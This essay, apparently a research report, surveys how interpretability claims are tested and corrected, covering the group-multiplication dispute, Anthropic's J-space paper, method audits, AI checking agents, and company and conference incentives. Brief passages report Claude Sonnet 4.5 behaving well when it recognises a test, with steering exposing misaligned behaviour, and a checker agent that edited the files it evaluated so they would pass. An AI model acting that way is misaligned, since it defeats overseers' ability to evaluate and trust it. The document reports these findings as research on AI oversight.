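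A smaller example with three objects shows why these accounts are hard to tell apart. The six permutations correspond to the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, each of which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. The identity has trace 2, a reflection has trace 0, and a rotation by 120 degrees has trace $2\cos 120^\circ = -1$. Suppose the correct result is BCA.

| Possible answer | Positions that match BCA (coset account) | Trace (matrix account) |
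|---|---|---|
| BCA | 3 | 2 |
| BAC | 1 | 0 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 |
| CBA | 1 | 0 |
| ABC | 0 | −1 |
| CAB | 0 | −1 |

The two scores differ by 1 in every row. Adding the same number to every score changes neither the ranking nor the probabilities computed from them, so you can't tell from the outputs which method the network uses. The same relation holds for five objects and the 4 × 4 matrices that mattered most in the main network Chughtai and colleagues studied.

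Much of their evidence therefore fits both accounts. The network's outputs had a correlation of 0.77 with the trace of those 4 × 4 matrices and 0.51 with a simpler pattern based on whether a permutation is even or odd. Together the two patterns explained 84.8% of the variation in the outputs. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden activations that matched $\rho(ab)$ for the 4 × 4 matrices, the network's loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. This shows that the network needs that part, but not that the network computes it by multiplying matrices.

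Stander and colleagues looked for predictions that followed only from their account. Each hidden neuron adds a number $L$, which depends on the first permutation, to a number $R$, which depends on the second, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. In their example, $L$ and $R$ can each be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, and they cancel out exactly when the combined permutation puts a certain object in a certain position. Of the 25 equally common combinations, five have a sum of zero, ten have a positive sum and ten have a negative sum. The neuron outputs zero in 15 cases, but the object is in that position in only five of them, so other neurons have to make up for the lost information.

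If this is right, the network should improve when each neuron outputs $|L+R|$ instead, because that output is zero only in the five relevant cases. Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, and the average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$, an improvement the matrix account gives no reason to expect. Reversing the sign of $L$ alone, which prevents the cancellation, reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signs left it at 100%.

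They found one case of multiplication, the rule about even and odd permutations. Each matrix in that case is a single number, 1 or −1, so the two accounts coincide. They could not find the larger matrices anywhere in the weights.

Chughtai and colleagues had every weight and input, worked in a well-understood branch of mathematics, and published their code. Their explanation still fell short because their tests measured how well the network matched the matrix account, and no one had yet proposed a rival that would match equally well. Full access made it easy for others to rebuild the experiment, but someone still had to think of the rival explanation. Chughtai also discussed the project with the critics, and Nanda told them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

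In October 2024, 20 months after the matrix account appeared, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) made a third attempt in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Lan and colleagues credit this paper with reconciling the two accounts. It uses compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy with less computation than testing every input. An explanation that misses something important gives a weak guarantee or saves little computation. Both sides can accept this measure, though another explanation could also give a good guarantee.

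### A workspace inside Claude

Claims about closed models are much harder to check. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reported that on July 6, 2026, Anthropic announced it had found a small internal workspace where Claude holds and manipulates ideas without putting them into words. This workspace has been compared to the one in global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once. Anthropic's researchers take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

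The technical paper is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026). Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at one token would change the last layer at that token and all later ones. They then averaged over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

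$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. The averaging is meant to separate concepts the model could talk about in many contexts from those that happen to affect its answer to one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues use the name "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a few of these word directions.

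In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then answered that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello", but it continued the passage in Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning.

Outsiders can't repeat any of this on Claude, because calculating $J_\ell$ requires the model's weights and customers see only its text. The results they can't check include those that matter most for safety. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-space sometimes contains words such as "fake" and "fictional" when Claude is being tested, and that removing them can expose harmful tendencies that Claude otherwise conceals.

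The method itself is easy to try elsewhere because anyone with an open-weights model can apply the formula. The website Neuronpedia shows the method's results for several open models, and Hugging Face's explanatory article *J-Space* reproduces a small example. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weights model. Anthropic had invited his commentary and published it alongside other experts' commentaries in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

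These replications make it less likely that the method works only for Anthropic, but they can't confirm the figures for Claude. A failed replication would also be hard to interpret, because the open model might lack the workspace that Claude has. The failure to find introspection in Llama 3.1 405B was hard to interpret for the same reason.

Commenters also checked the claims informally in the LessWrong discussion *a global workspace in language models*. They tried their own prompts and found strange, seemingly off-topic words in the early layers. This confirms a known limitation, since Gurnee and colleagues had already warned that the lens gives mostly meaningless results in roughly the first third of the model.

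The most detailed published critique came from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. They consider the result a landmark but doubt that Anthropic has fully demonstrated "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the human workspace. They proposed showing the model an image at gradually increasing contrast. If the theory applies, the J-space should switch on abruptly while earlier layers respond gradually. They also noted that the J-space seems to hold about 25 concepts at a time, while most estimates for human working memory are three or four.

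Anthropic added analyses while the two critics were still writing. In one, the J-space quickly settled on a single interpretation of ambiguous input in the later layers. Another grouped the roughly 25 concepts into about six coherent ideas. The criticism was unusually fast in one sense, since the exchange took place in May and June, before the paper was public. But Anthropic chose the critics, and only Anthropic could run the experiments on Claude.

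The dispute is also hard to settle because no one has specified how abrupt the switch must be, or how few ideas the J-space may hold, for the J-space to count as a workspace. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the full architecture that the theory describes in the brain, and they say their lens captures the workspace only approximately. These caveats are sensible, but they make the claim harder to refute. The claim is also worded inconsistently. In the paper, Claude "struggles" with complex reasoning without its J-space, while in Anthropic's summary it "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". A retest that found moderate impairment would support the paper but contradict the summary.

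### What audits of method found

Critics can work faster if authors state what their conclusions depend on. *Position*, published in May 2026, uses the name circuit in GPT-2 small as an example. Concluding that the circuit causes the behavior requires assuming that it includes every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate other pathways, and that the chosen score captures the behavior. Each assumption suggests an experiment. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can activate a dormant pathway.

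None of the ten papers in the main audit had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have shown a core assumption to be false, and three partly examined how sensitive their results were. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without explaining why, and three others did so in part. The remaining two, both critiques of existing methods, distinguished a good score from evidence for a causal claim.

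The larger audit of 30 papers is much weaker evidence. Its coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they would have missed any section on assumptions in the main text. They found that 19 papers used a score in place of a stated assumption under a strict rule and 26 under a lenient one. The coders' agreement on how well papers disclosed their assumptions was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The audit also contains a factual error, as Anthropic's 2023 SAE paper is listed as a study of GPT-2 when it was a study of a one-layer model. The main audit is more reliable because it covered the full papers, but only one person coded it and the authors picked the sample to support their argument.

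*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* examines missing statistical controls. Its example uses a randomly initialized version of the language model BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in the random activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold of $p < 0.05$. Testing 100 unrelated patterns at that threshold will produce about five such correlations by chance. A standard correction for multiple tests removes the problem.

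A probe on the same random network also did better than guessing. The random-network control helps there, but no such correction would. Researchers can also randomize only one block of layers, or use a partly trained version of the network, to find where a trained network's extra information comes from.

Such controls wouldn't have settled the dispute about groups, because the trained networks contain the structure that both accounts describe. Either account would probably have fit them better than it fit a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the observations equally well. Resolving it takes an experiment for which the explanations predict different results, such as the change to $|L+R|$.

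### Can AI agents do the checking?

If checking takes hours of expert time, automating it could make corrections faster. In February 2026, Bai and colleagues released a study of MechEvalAgent, a system they built on Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. It reads a research report, reruns the code, compares the results with the conclusions, and tests whether the findings extend to new models or data.

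In the study's 30 research outputs, MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems (77%) that human experts had found, and another 51 that they had missed. It usually checked work by AI agents in less than half an hour and work by people in about an hour. Its judgments agreed with the experts' more than 80% of the time. When the researchers didn't let it run the code, agreement fell to about 45%, which shows how much a checker loses when authors don't release working code.

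In the clearest contradiction, an AI agent replicating the name circuit concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis. But the circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, so on average it slightly preferred the wrong one. In another agent's project, disabling the supposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random components. Across all 30 outputs, 23.3% failed the check for whether the evidence justified the conclusions.

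These failure rates don't apply to published papers, since most of the outputs came from AI agents. Requiring each output to pass a check in all three runs also made failures more likely. Only one expert reviewed each output, and the experts were authors of the study. In early trials, the checker sometimes edited the files it was supposed to evaluate so that they would pass.

MechEvalAgent mostly compares reported results with reruns, and conclusions with results. This catches a false statement about a circuit's score, but not necessarily a mistake like the matrix account, where the explanation could be wrong even if the numbers are right. Its tests on new models come closer to testing an interpretation, but the human experts found some of them too shallow. For example, it sometimes checked only whether the early layers had the same general function in another model.

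The system in *Mechanist* (August 2026) worked only from the main claims of 16 papers, without seeing the papers or their code. Three human experts rated its work, giving average scores of 87.2% for use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for carrying out experiments and 86.5% for analysis. Claude Code on its own scored roughly 9 to 13% lower. On claims about safety, where errors could matter most, the overall score was only 67.4%.

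These percentages measure how well the system worked. The paper doesn't report how many of the 16 claims held up. The rating for analysis depends partly on whether the system's interpretation agrees with the original paper or plausibly explains why it doesn't. This is reasonable if the original paper is right, but if it's wrong, a system can get a good score by repeating its mistake, and the language model behind the system may have been trained on that paper.

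Designing experiments from the claim alone is still a better test than rerunning the original code, because a new design doesn't automatically repeat the original choices. To test an interpretation, the system would also have to propose a competing explanation and find an experiment that distinguishes the two, as Stander and colleagues did. Neither study measures how often AI agents can do that.

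## Do AI companies and startups gain or lose by correcting themselves?

Faster checking only helps if the people who get a bad result publish it, and many of them work for companies that have made promises about interpretability or sell it. Google DeepMind published its negative result on SAEs eight months before it set out a full new strategy. The startup Goodfire made its broadest criticism of SAEs only when it had something else to offer. Neither seems to have lost much by doing this, but outsiders can't count the bad results that companies don't publish.

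### What a large lab has at stake

A large lab has good reasons to find out early whether an interpretability method fails. It uses these tools on its own models, so it could miss a fault in a product if a tool is misleading. Training SAEs on a large model also takes a lot of computing power, which the lab wastes if a simple probe does better. And a company that doesn't sell the method can admit that the method fell short of expectations without losing customers.

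Amodei's 2025 essay shows why a company might wait to correct itself. He announced a goal for 2027, invited readers to apply for jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team, and said the company would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in industries that need explanations for decisions. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*, Anthropic had already said, when it raised $3.5 billion from investors in March 2025, that some of the money would go to interpretability research. An employee who publishes a negative result in this position makes the goal look further away, gives job applicants a reason to hesitate, and spares competitors from trying the same thing.

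### DeepMind's notes and its publication rules

Smith and colleagues published DeepMind's negative result as informal notes on March 26, 2025. They said they hadn't considered the material "a good fit for turning into a paper" but thought other researchers might benefit from it.

Six days later, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025). The new rules required several approvals before publication and put a six-month embargo on certain papers (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The newspaper described the embargoed papers as "strategic" papers on generative AI, according to *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*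 (Slashdot, 2025).

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the newspaper DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models did worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, the rules can stop a company's researchers from publishing criticism of its own claims or a rival's.

All four accounts go back to one newspaper article, and the examples they relay don't concern interpretability. The SAE result was also an easy case for such rules because it came from a model that anyone could download and criticized a research method that many other groups used. Its publication shows that DeepMind didn't block every negative result, but it is little evidence of how Google would treat a bad result on Gemini, its commercial model. There is also no evidence that the rules led the team to choose informal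 notes.

The team was blunter about its own record at the end of the year, writing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and had made "significant tactical errors". It had measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of active latents. New designs kept improving this accuracy, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. The team felt that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable.

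The team had learned far more from what it calls proxy tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for a goal on future ones. It doubted that it could have reached its decision about SAEs with any confidence without them. The team now starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting or a probe, and designs a new method only after those have failed. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to stop after two weeks and look for a task that can test their findings.

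Nanda has been equally open about the larger goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, summarized him as thinking that the most ambitious vision of interpretability is "probably dead". In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for work that researchers can test on today's models instead of attempts to understand a model completely.

Some critics think this standard introduces a bias of its own. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability research has extra burdens but must compete with baselines that don't, so the work that survives is work that raises scores rather than improves understanding. A company team that judges methods by practical tasks will soon drop a useless one, but it has less reason to ask whether a useful method gives a true explanation. The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can test understanding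 too. For example, researchers can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it.

### Anthropic's deadline

Anthropic's goal for 2027 is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei also wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, and compared this to an MRI scan.

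The deadline is clear, but the goal is hard to check because nobody knows how many problems a model has. If researchers find 40, that could be most of them or a small fraction. Planting problems avoids this difficulty. In an experiment that Amodei describes, one team planted a problem in a model and several others looked for it. Multiple teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But a planted problem may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

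Amodei acknowledged that much remained to be done. He wrote that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, compared with the 30 million latents his company had found in Claude 3 Sonnet. But his main text doesn't mention that SAEs had already done poorly against other methods in two 2024 studies.

One later test of the goal was the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which the DeepMind team recounts in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's usual tests found misaligned behavior in 0% of cases, but only because the model had become much better at recognizing a test and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used steering to weaken this recognition. In its simplest form, the method takes the activations on two contrasting prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and subtracts the difference:

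$$v = a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad a' = a - \alpha v.$$

Here $a$ is the model's activation during the audit, $a'$ is the altered activation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With this kind of steering, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%.

The audit is good evidence for interpretability, because working inside the model revealed a problem that ordinary tests had missed. It is less encouraging for SAEs, which did not beat the best steering vector, made from a single pair of prompts. The 8% figure should be read with some caution, since the DeepMind team warns that it is hard to tell whether steering has removed a model's awareness of being tested or changed its behavior in some other way.

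Neither this audit nor Anthropic's 2026 work on Claude's J-space shows how close the company is to detecting most problems.

Anthropic's staff have criticized the company's methods in public. Some of them helped write the 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. The DeepMind team later referred readers to that review for a list of flaws in SAEs. Sam Marks conceded in the LessWrong exchange that a simple baseline had lowered his confidence in one use of SAEs. Chris Olah has said that a large fraction of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. If he is right, most problems would have to lie in the part researchers can observe for Anthropic to meet its goal.

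OpenAI made one of the 16 claims in the earlier comparison and none of the corrections, though it disclosed from the start that very few of its neuron explanations had high scores.

### Goodfire's business

A startup that has built its product on a method can't absorb that method's failure as easily. Goodfire was in this position. Its first funding announcement, Business Wire's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box*, said that its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had founded DeepMind's interpretability team. The announcement promised developers "precise controls to steer model output" and compared this to brain surgery.

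| Date | Business | Role of SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7 million in seed funding | Not named in the announcement |
| September 2024 | Public preview | Users adjust SAE latents in Llama 3 8B |
| December 2024 | Paid service, Ember | Customers search for latents and adjust them |
| April 2025 | $50 million at a $200 million valuation | Among the team's listed achievements |
| February 2026 | $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation | Not named in the announcement |

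Goodfire disclosed several faults as soon as it launched the preview. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, McGrath and his colleagues reported that some latents reliably changed the model's behavior while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. To suppress a behavior, users often had to turn down several near-duplicate latents. Automatic descriptions worked poorly for many of the most influential latents, which tend to be active on punctuation and special tokens. The list was candid for a product launch, but the post described no comparison with a simpler way of steering.

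Goodfire was already charging for access to SAE latents when DeepMind published its negative result. Contrary Research, which profiles startups for investors, lists the prices as $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller Llama model and $1.90 for the larger one.

Goodfire announced its $50 million round three weeks after DeepMind posted its negative results, with Anthropic among the investors. PYMNTS relays a report that this was Anthropic's first investment in another startup. The announcement, as printed in Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), credits the company's researchers with pioneering SAEs and quotes Amodei calling interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable. The investors may have agreed to the terms before DeepMind's post appeared, so the timing doesn't show that they had considered the results and disagreed.

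Investors could soon read about the dispute in a 2025 profile of the company by Contrary Research, which listed the debate about interpretability as a business risk and cited Nanda's doubts. Contrary Research also warned that customers might lose trust in the whole system if some latents had misleading labels. The company's next funding round still valued it at more than six times its valuation in the previous round.

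Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, still presented SAEs as a strength in 2025. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, he argued that interpretability would advance through methods that improve with more computing power, and wrote that "we already have such methods" in SAEs and their relatives. He also mentioned a newer approach under development that breaks down a model's parameters instead of its activations.

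The change came on February 5, 2026, the day Goodfire announced its $150 million round. McGrath wrote in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that the field relied heavily on methods like SAEs, although much of what networks represent has a curved structure that these methods don't capture well. He still used SAE latents to illustrate how a model learns from a text. But the company's main example of practical success, a method that halved a language model's false statements, used a probe to reward the model during training.

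The announcement, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, describes a platform for designing models and doesn't mention SAEs. In a note added to its 2024 post that month, the company also said it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. The note gives no reason, and a company may retire a product because it costs too much to run or has few users.

### How an SAE breaks up a curve

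Goodfire explained its criticism in more detail later in 2026, in its post *The World Inside Neural Networks*. Some concepts, such as the months of the year, have a natural order or cycle, and language models tend to represent them along a curve. Goodfire argues that SAEs "shatter" such curves into many small pieces that seem unrelated.

A small calculation shows how training can cause this. Suppose a model places the 12 months evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that a month at angle $\theta$ has activations $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and January is at 30 degrees.

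1. An SAE with four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, rebuilds January from two of them with activations of 0.87 and 0.5. The sparsity penalty is about $1.37\lambda$.
2. An SAE with 12 latents, each pointing at one month, rebuilds January with a single activation of 1. The penalty is $\lambda$.

The second SAE has a lower penalty for eight of the months and the same penalty for the other four, so training favors it if the dictionary has room. A researcher who reads its labels sees 12 separate concepts and can't tell that December is next to January. This is a serious fault for someone who wants to know how the model reasons about dates, but someone who only needs to detect mentions of January would prefer the separate latent.

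Goodfire's example is a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" to "wire". The company listed 23 latents that together rebuild the curve. None of their automatic labels, such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Words related to absorption", refers to rhyme. Goodfire chose this example itself, and the labels may be partly at fault. It found the curve with a new method that it had not yet published, so outsiders could not test whether the method does better in general.

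The post also includes a steering experiment on a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. Moving the model's activations along a curve made the predicted car move smoothly, while moving them in a straight line garbled the images or made the car jump. The experiment shows why the shape matters, but it tested straight-line steering, not an SAE. Goodfire still calls SAEs valuable tools for breaking down a model at scale and says researchers can reconstruct such curves from SAE latents.

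### What Goodfire has told customers

Goodfire made its strongest practical case for SAEs in work for Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that wanted to detect personal information in messages to its AI agents. The builders could not train on customers' real data, so they used synthetic examples. In Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, the two companies report that SAE probes carried over from synthetic to real data "much better than other probes". DeepMind and the MIT team had found the opposite when their test data differed from the training data.

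Both findings could be right, because the tasks differ. But Goodfire had an interest in this result, and outsiders can't rerun the test on private customer data. Goodfire staff were also less positive in an interview for the podcast Latent Space, where they discussed why SAE latents sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations. The show notes list three tasks where this happens, including one involving personal information.

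Goodfire also claims on its customer page that the SAE probes cost 15 to 500 times less than having a language model judge each message, with comparable results. This is a good reason to use a probe, but not to use an SAE. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, each token has 4,096 activations in a layer, so an ordinary linear probe needs about 4,096 multiplications per token. A probe on 16 SAE latents needs at least 16 times as many, or about 65,000. Running a second model of that size as the judge takes about 8 billion, so either kind of probe uses almost no compute by comparison.

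### Did the alternative come first?

Goodfire admitted particular faults in its SAEs from the start, when it had nothing to replace them with. It criticized SAEs in general about 16 months later, when it had new research methods and its business no longer depended on selling access to latents. The evidence for that criticism was older, and in its post Goodfire cites a 2024 paper by Engels and colleagues for the finding that language models represent days and months as loops.

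This order of events doesn't prove that the company held anything back. Researchers often see what is wrong with an explanation only once they have a better one, as happened in the dispute over group multiplication. Goodfire had also hired people with different ideas. Atticus Geiger, the first author listed on the 2026 post, had co-written one of the first negative results on SAEs in 2024.

DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing SAE research with less to replace it. The team had linear probes, a good substitute for one task, and a short list of other research directions. But it had no SAE service to sell, so it could publish the result without telling customers they had bought the wrong thing. With only one company of each kind to compare, we can't tell how much this difference mattered.

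### The results nobody publishes

Outsiders see only the negative results a lab publishes, so they can't tell what share of the total those are. A lab that published one negative result may have had only that one, or it may have had 20. The Financial Times' sources suggest that DeepMind withheld some unfavorable work, but they don't indicate how much, or whether any of it concerned interpretability.

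Companies can also change direction without explaining why. A longtime skeptic of the field commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, thanking Nanda for writing it and adding, "Most people pivot quietly." Tilde released an SAE product a week before its competitor Goodfire released Ember. By August 2025, Tilde had shifted to infrastructure that makes interpretability models cheaper to train, according to Contrary Research. It may have shifted because of the negative results or because infrastructure was a better business.

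Former employees have revealed little about interpretability. Hyperdimensional reports that Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee, said he left his earlier interpretability research pessimistic about its future. Such a loss of confidence often doesn't come from a single failed experiment, so it might not be visible even if every lab published all its negative results.

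## Do universities, conferences and forums reward people who refute a result?

No company can stop university researchers from publishing an unfavorable result, but they need a reason to spend months on one. In 2026, the machine learning conference NeurIPS began to offer more recognition for such work. New methods still seem to earn more recognition, although the evidence is thin. A search found no count of awards or citations for refutations of interpretability claims, and nothing on how universities weigh refutations in hiring.

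Refutations get published. The scrambling test for saliency maps came out as a workshop paper and then as a full conference paper in the same year. The Bristol team's paper on SAEs and random networks took a year to get from preprint to ICLR, and in that time its claim became narrower and better supported. DeepMind published its negative result on SAEs as informal notes.

### A proposed track for refutations

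In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that a journal's editors can retract or correct a paper. The largest machine learning conferences generally have no such process, and nothing can force authors to withdraw a paper after acceptance. Critics have to use blogs, social media and public comments that few people read. One researcher found that a paper on a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned baseline, but thought the field wouldn't value a publication about this and described the problem only on Twitter.

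The new track would belong to a conference such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and would work roughly like this:

1. A critic submits evidence against a central claim of a published paper. Minor errors and complaints about missing credit don't qualify.
2. Reviewers check the evidence, and the authors of the original paper get a chance to respond.
3. The conference links an accepted critique to the original paper, as a journal does with a correction.

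Critics could also submit if they had reproduced the original results but thought the conclusion was wrong. This would suit interpretability, where critics have often confirmed the measurements but disputed what they mean.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that refutations have a harder time in review. Reviewers who don't care about the original paper find the critique uninteresting, and reviewers with ties to it may oppose the critique. Some people think conferences don't need a separate track for refutations because they already accept important ones, including an award-winning paper that questioned years of progress in reinforcement learning. But that paper examined publications up to six years old, so the field had already lost a lot of time.

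A track could also attract submissions that are petty, hostile or wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues describe critics who claimed that a defense against adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) wasn't robust, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise the claim. Letting the original authors respond during review should catch some of these errors.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the case for the track rests partly on anecdotes. Members of their team wrote the refutation in three of their five main examples. They know the obstacles at first hand, but their account may leave out critics who had an easier time.

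### What NeurIPS adopted

NeurIPS published Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal in its 2025 position paper track, but it hasn't created the track they asked for. It made two smaller changes in 2026. In April, NeurIPS (2026) added "Negative Results" to the paper types authors can choose in its main track. Under its reviewing guidelines, such a paper must contradict a popular belief and change how researchers approach an important question. It must also go deeper than reporting that an experiment didn't work, but it doesn't have to offer a fix.

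Some corrections of interpretability claims would probably meet this standard. Farquhar and colleagues' refutation of CCS, for example, combined a proof with experiments. It is less clear whether DeepMind's result on harmful requests would meet it, because the team offered several explanations for the SAEs' poor performance without establishing which was right.

The demand for surprising results also favors the first team to refute a claim. A second team that finds SAEs perform worse than linear probes would only confirm what many readers already believe, even though its result makes it less likely that the first was a fluke.

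The other change came in 2026, when the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge became an official NeurIPS track. Researchers in the challenge, which began in 2018, try to reproduce published papers. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* acknowledges that the field's usual standard of novelty doesn't easily reward such studies, and says that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation.

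The recognition is still limited. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* only covers studies that the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) has accepted. The studies must also concern papers published in 2025 or later, which excludes most of the 16 claims compared earlier. Researchers can present eligible studies at the conference's Sydney site, but the studies don't become part of the NeurIPS proceedings.

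### Workshops and journals

Smaller venues have invited negative results for longer. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results (2025), which covers language processing, accepted 16 of its 25 submissions in 2025, or 64%. The NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 that year, or about 25%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The workshop may be easier to get into, but far fewer people see its papers. It also hasn't grown. The ACL Anthology's page *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* lists between 15 and 26 papers a year since 2020, apparently counting each volume's front matter as a paper.

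The organizers of the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP ask for the kinds of evidence that have corrected many interpretability claims, such as trivial baselines that do suspiciously well. One paper on the program reports that neurons specific to one language don't help a model transfer what it has learned to another language. In 2026, the workshop also invited authors to nominate the original positive result for a joint discussion. This brings critics and original authors together, as Schaeffer and colleagues had proposed, though in a much smaller setting.

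Another workshop series is "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB). Its 2025 call, ICBINB's *[CFP] ICLR 2025 workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, announced an award for the most surprising negative result. The organizers devoted their ICLR 2026 meeting to the limitations of language models.

TMLR gives certificates to reproducibility studies. In July 2025, it certified a rerun of a paper that traces how language models handle facts and counterfactual statements (TMLR, 2025). A month earlier, it certified a rerun of a study on networks that base their decisions on named concepts. A certificate recognizes the checking and doesn't mean the original claim failed.

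Authors have also occasionally had an incentive to correct themselves. Machine Learning Retrospectives, a workshop at ICML and NeurIPS in 2020, invited researchers to point out mistakes in their own earlier papers.

### What a forum post brings

A forum can recognize a negative result within days or weeks, without waiting for reviewers. In the LessWrong discussion where Marks copied his exchange with Nanda, an editor announced that the site would feature DeepMind's post. The editor liked that the team had reported negative results and explained its change of direction, and called the post "pretty well-calibrated about the extent of the update", meaning that the team had changed its mind about as much as the evidence justified. A conference reviewer judges the evidence for a result and would have less reason to reward a change of mind.

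Readers also checked parts of the post, and one noticed a mistake in a figure caption. Another questioned the team's new training penalty, which was meant to break up latents that are active very often, because such latents might represent something real in the model. A team member agreed that this was plausible. The team would probably have tested the penalty further if it had continued with SAEs, but thought it was better to release the idea than to withhold it. The critic then admitted overlooking a section where the team raised the same concern.

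Review on forums is fast, but it depends on who happens to read the post. Nobody has to rerun the experiments, and a reader can't easily tell whether anyone has. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that debates on social media can be decided by an author's following rather than the evidence.

A result from the training program MATS received less attention. In 2023, researchers there compared ways of finding a direction for a concept in a model's activations. The simplest method, subtracting the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, worked best for classifying texts and steering the model combined. Linear probes classified well but mostly relied on accidental patterns, and their directions were useless for steering. The comparison didn't include SAEs because they were only just emerging. The researchers described the results in a LessWrong post, and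 formally published them only as one figure in a paper on representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons. One of the researchers wrote in the discussion of DeepMind's post that the results should probably have received more attention, and that a separate paper might have helped.

### Mentors who help test their own methods

MATS has also produced better-known corrections, including Makelov and Lange's test of DAS and Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of SAEs with simple baselines. Nanda co-wrote both papers, although he had a stake in the methods they tested.

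A mentor who helped build the method can tell a junior researcher whether the method failed or the experiment was badly set up. Schaeffer and colleagues write that junior researchers who can't reproduce work from a famous lab may face unfair criticism and come to doubt themselves. Having a well-known mentor on the paper makes it harder for critics to blame the failure on inexperience.

But the arrangement depends on the mentor. Nanda was willing to publish evidence against methods he had used, but another mentor might steer a student toward a safer project, and nobody outside would know. It is also unknown whether publishing a refutation helped these researchers find jobs.

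### Critics of the whole program

Some critics argued against interpretability without running experiments. In summer 2023, before Anthropic published its first SAE paper, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie posted *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. It began as a response to Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer. Segerie warned readers that he had erred on the side of making his claims too strong.

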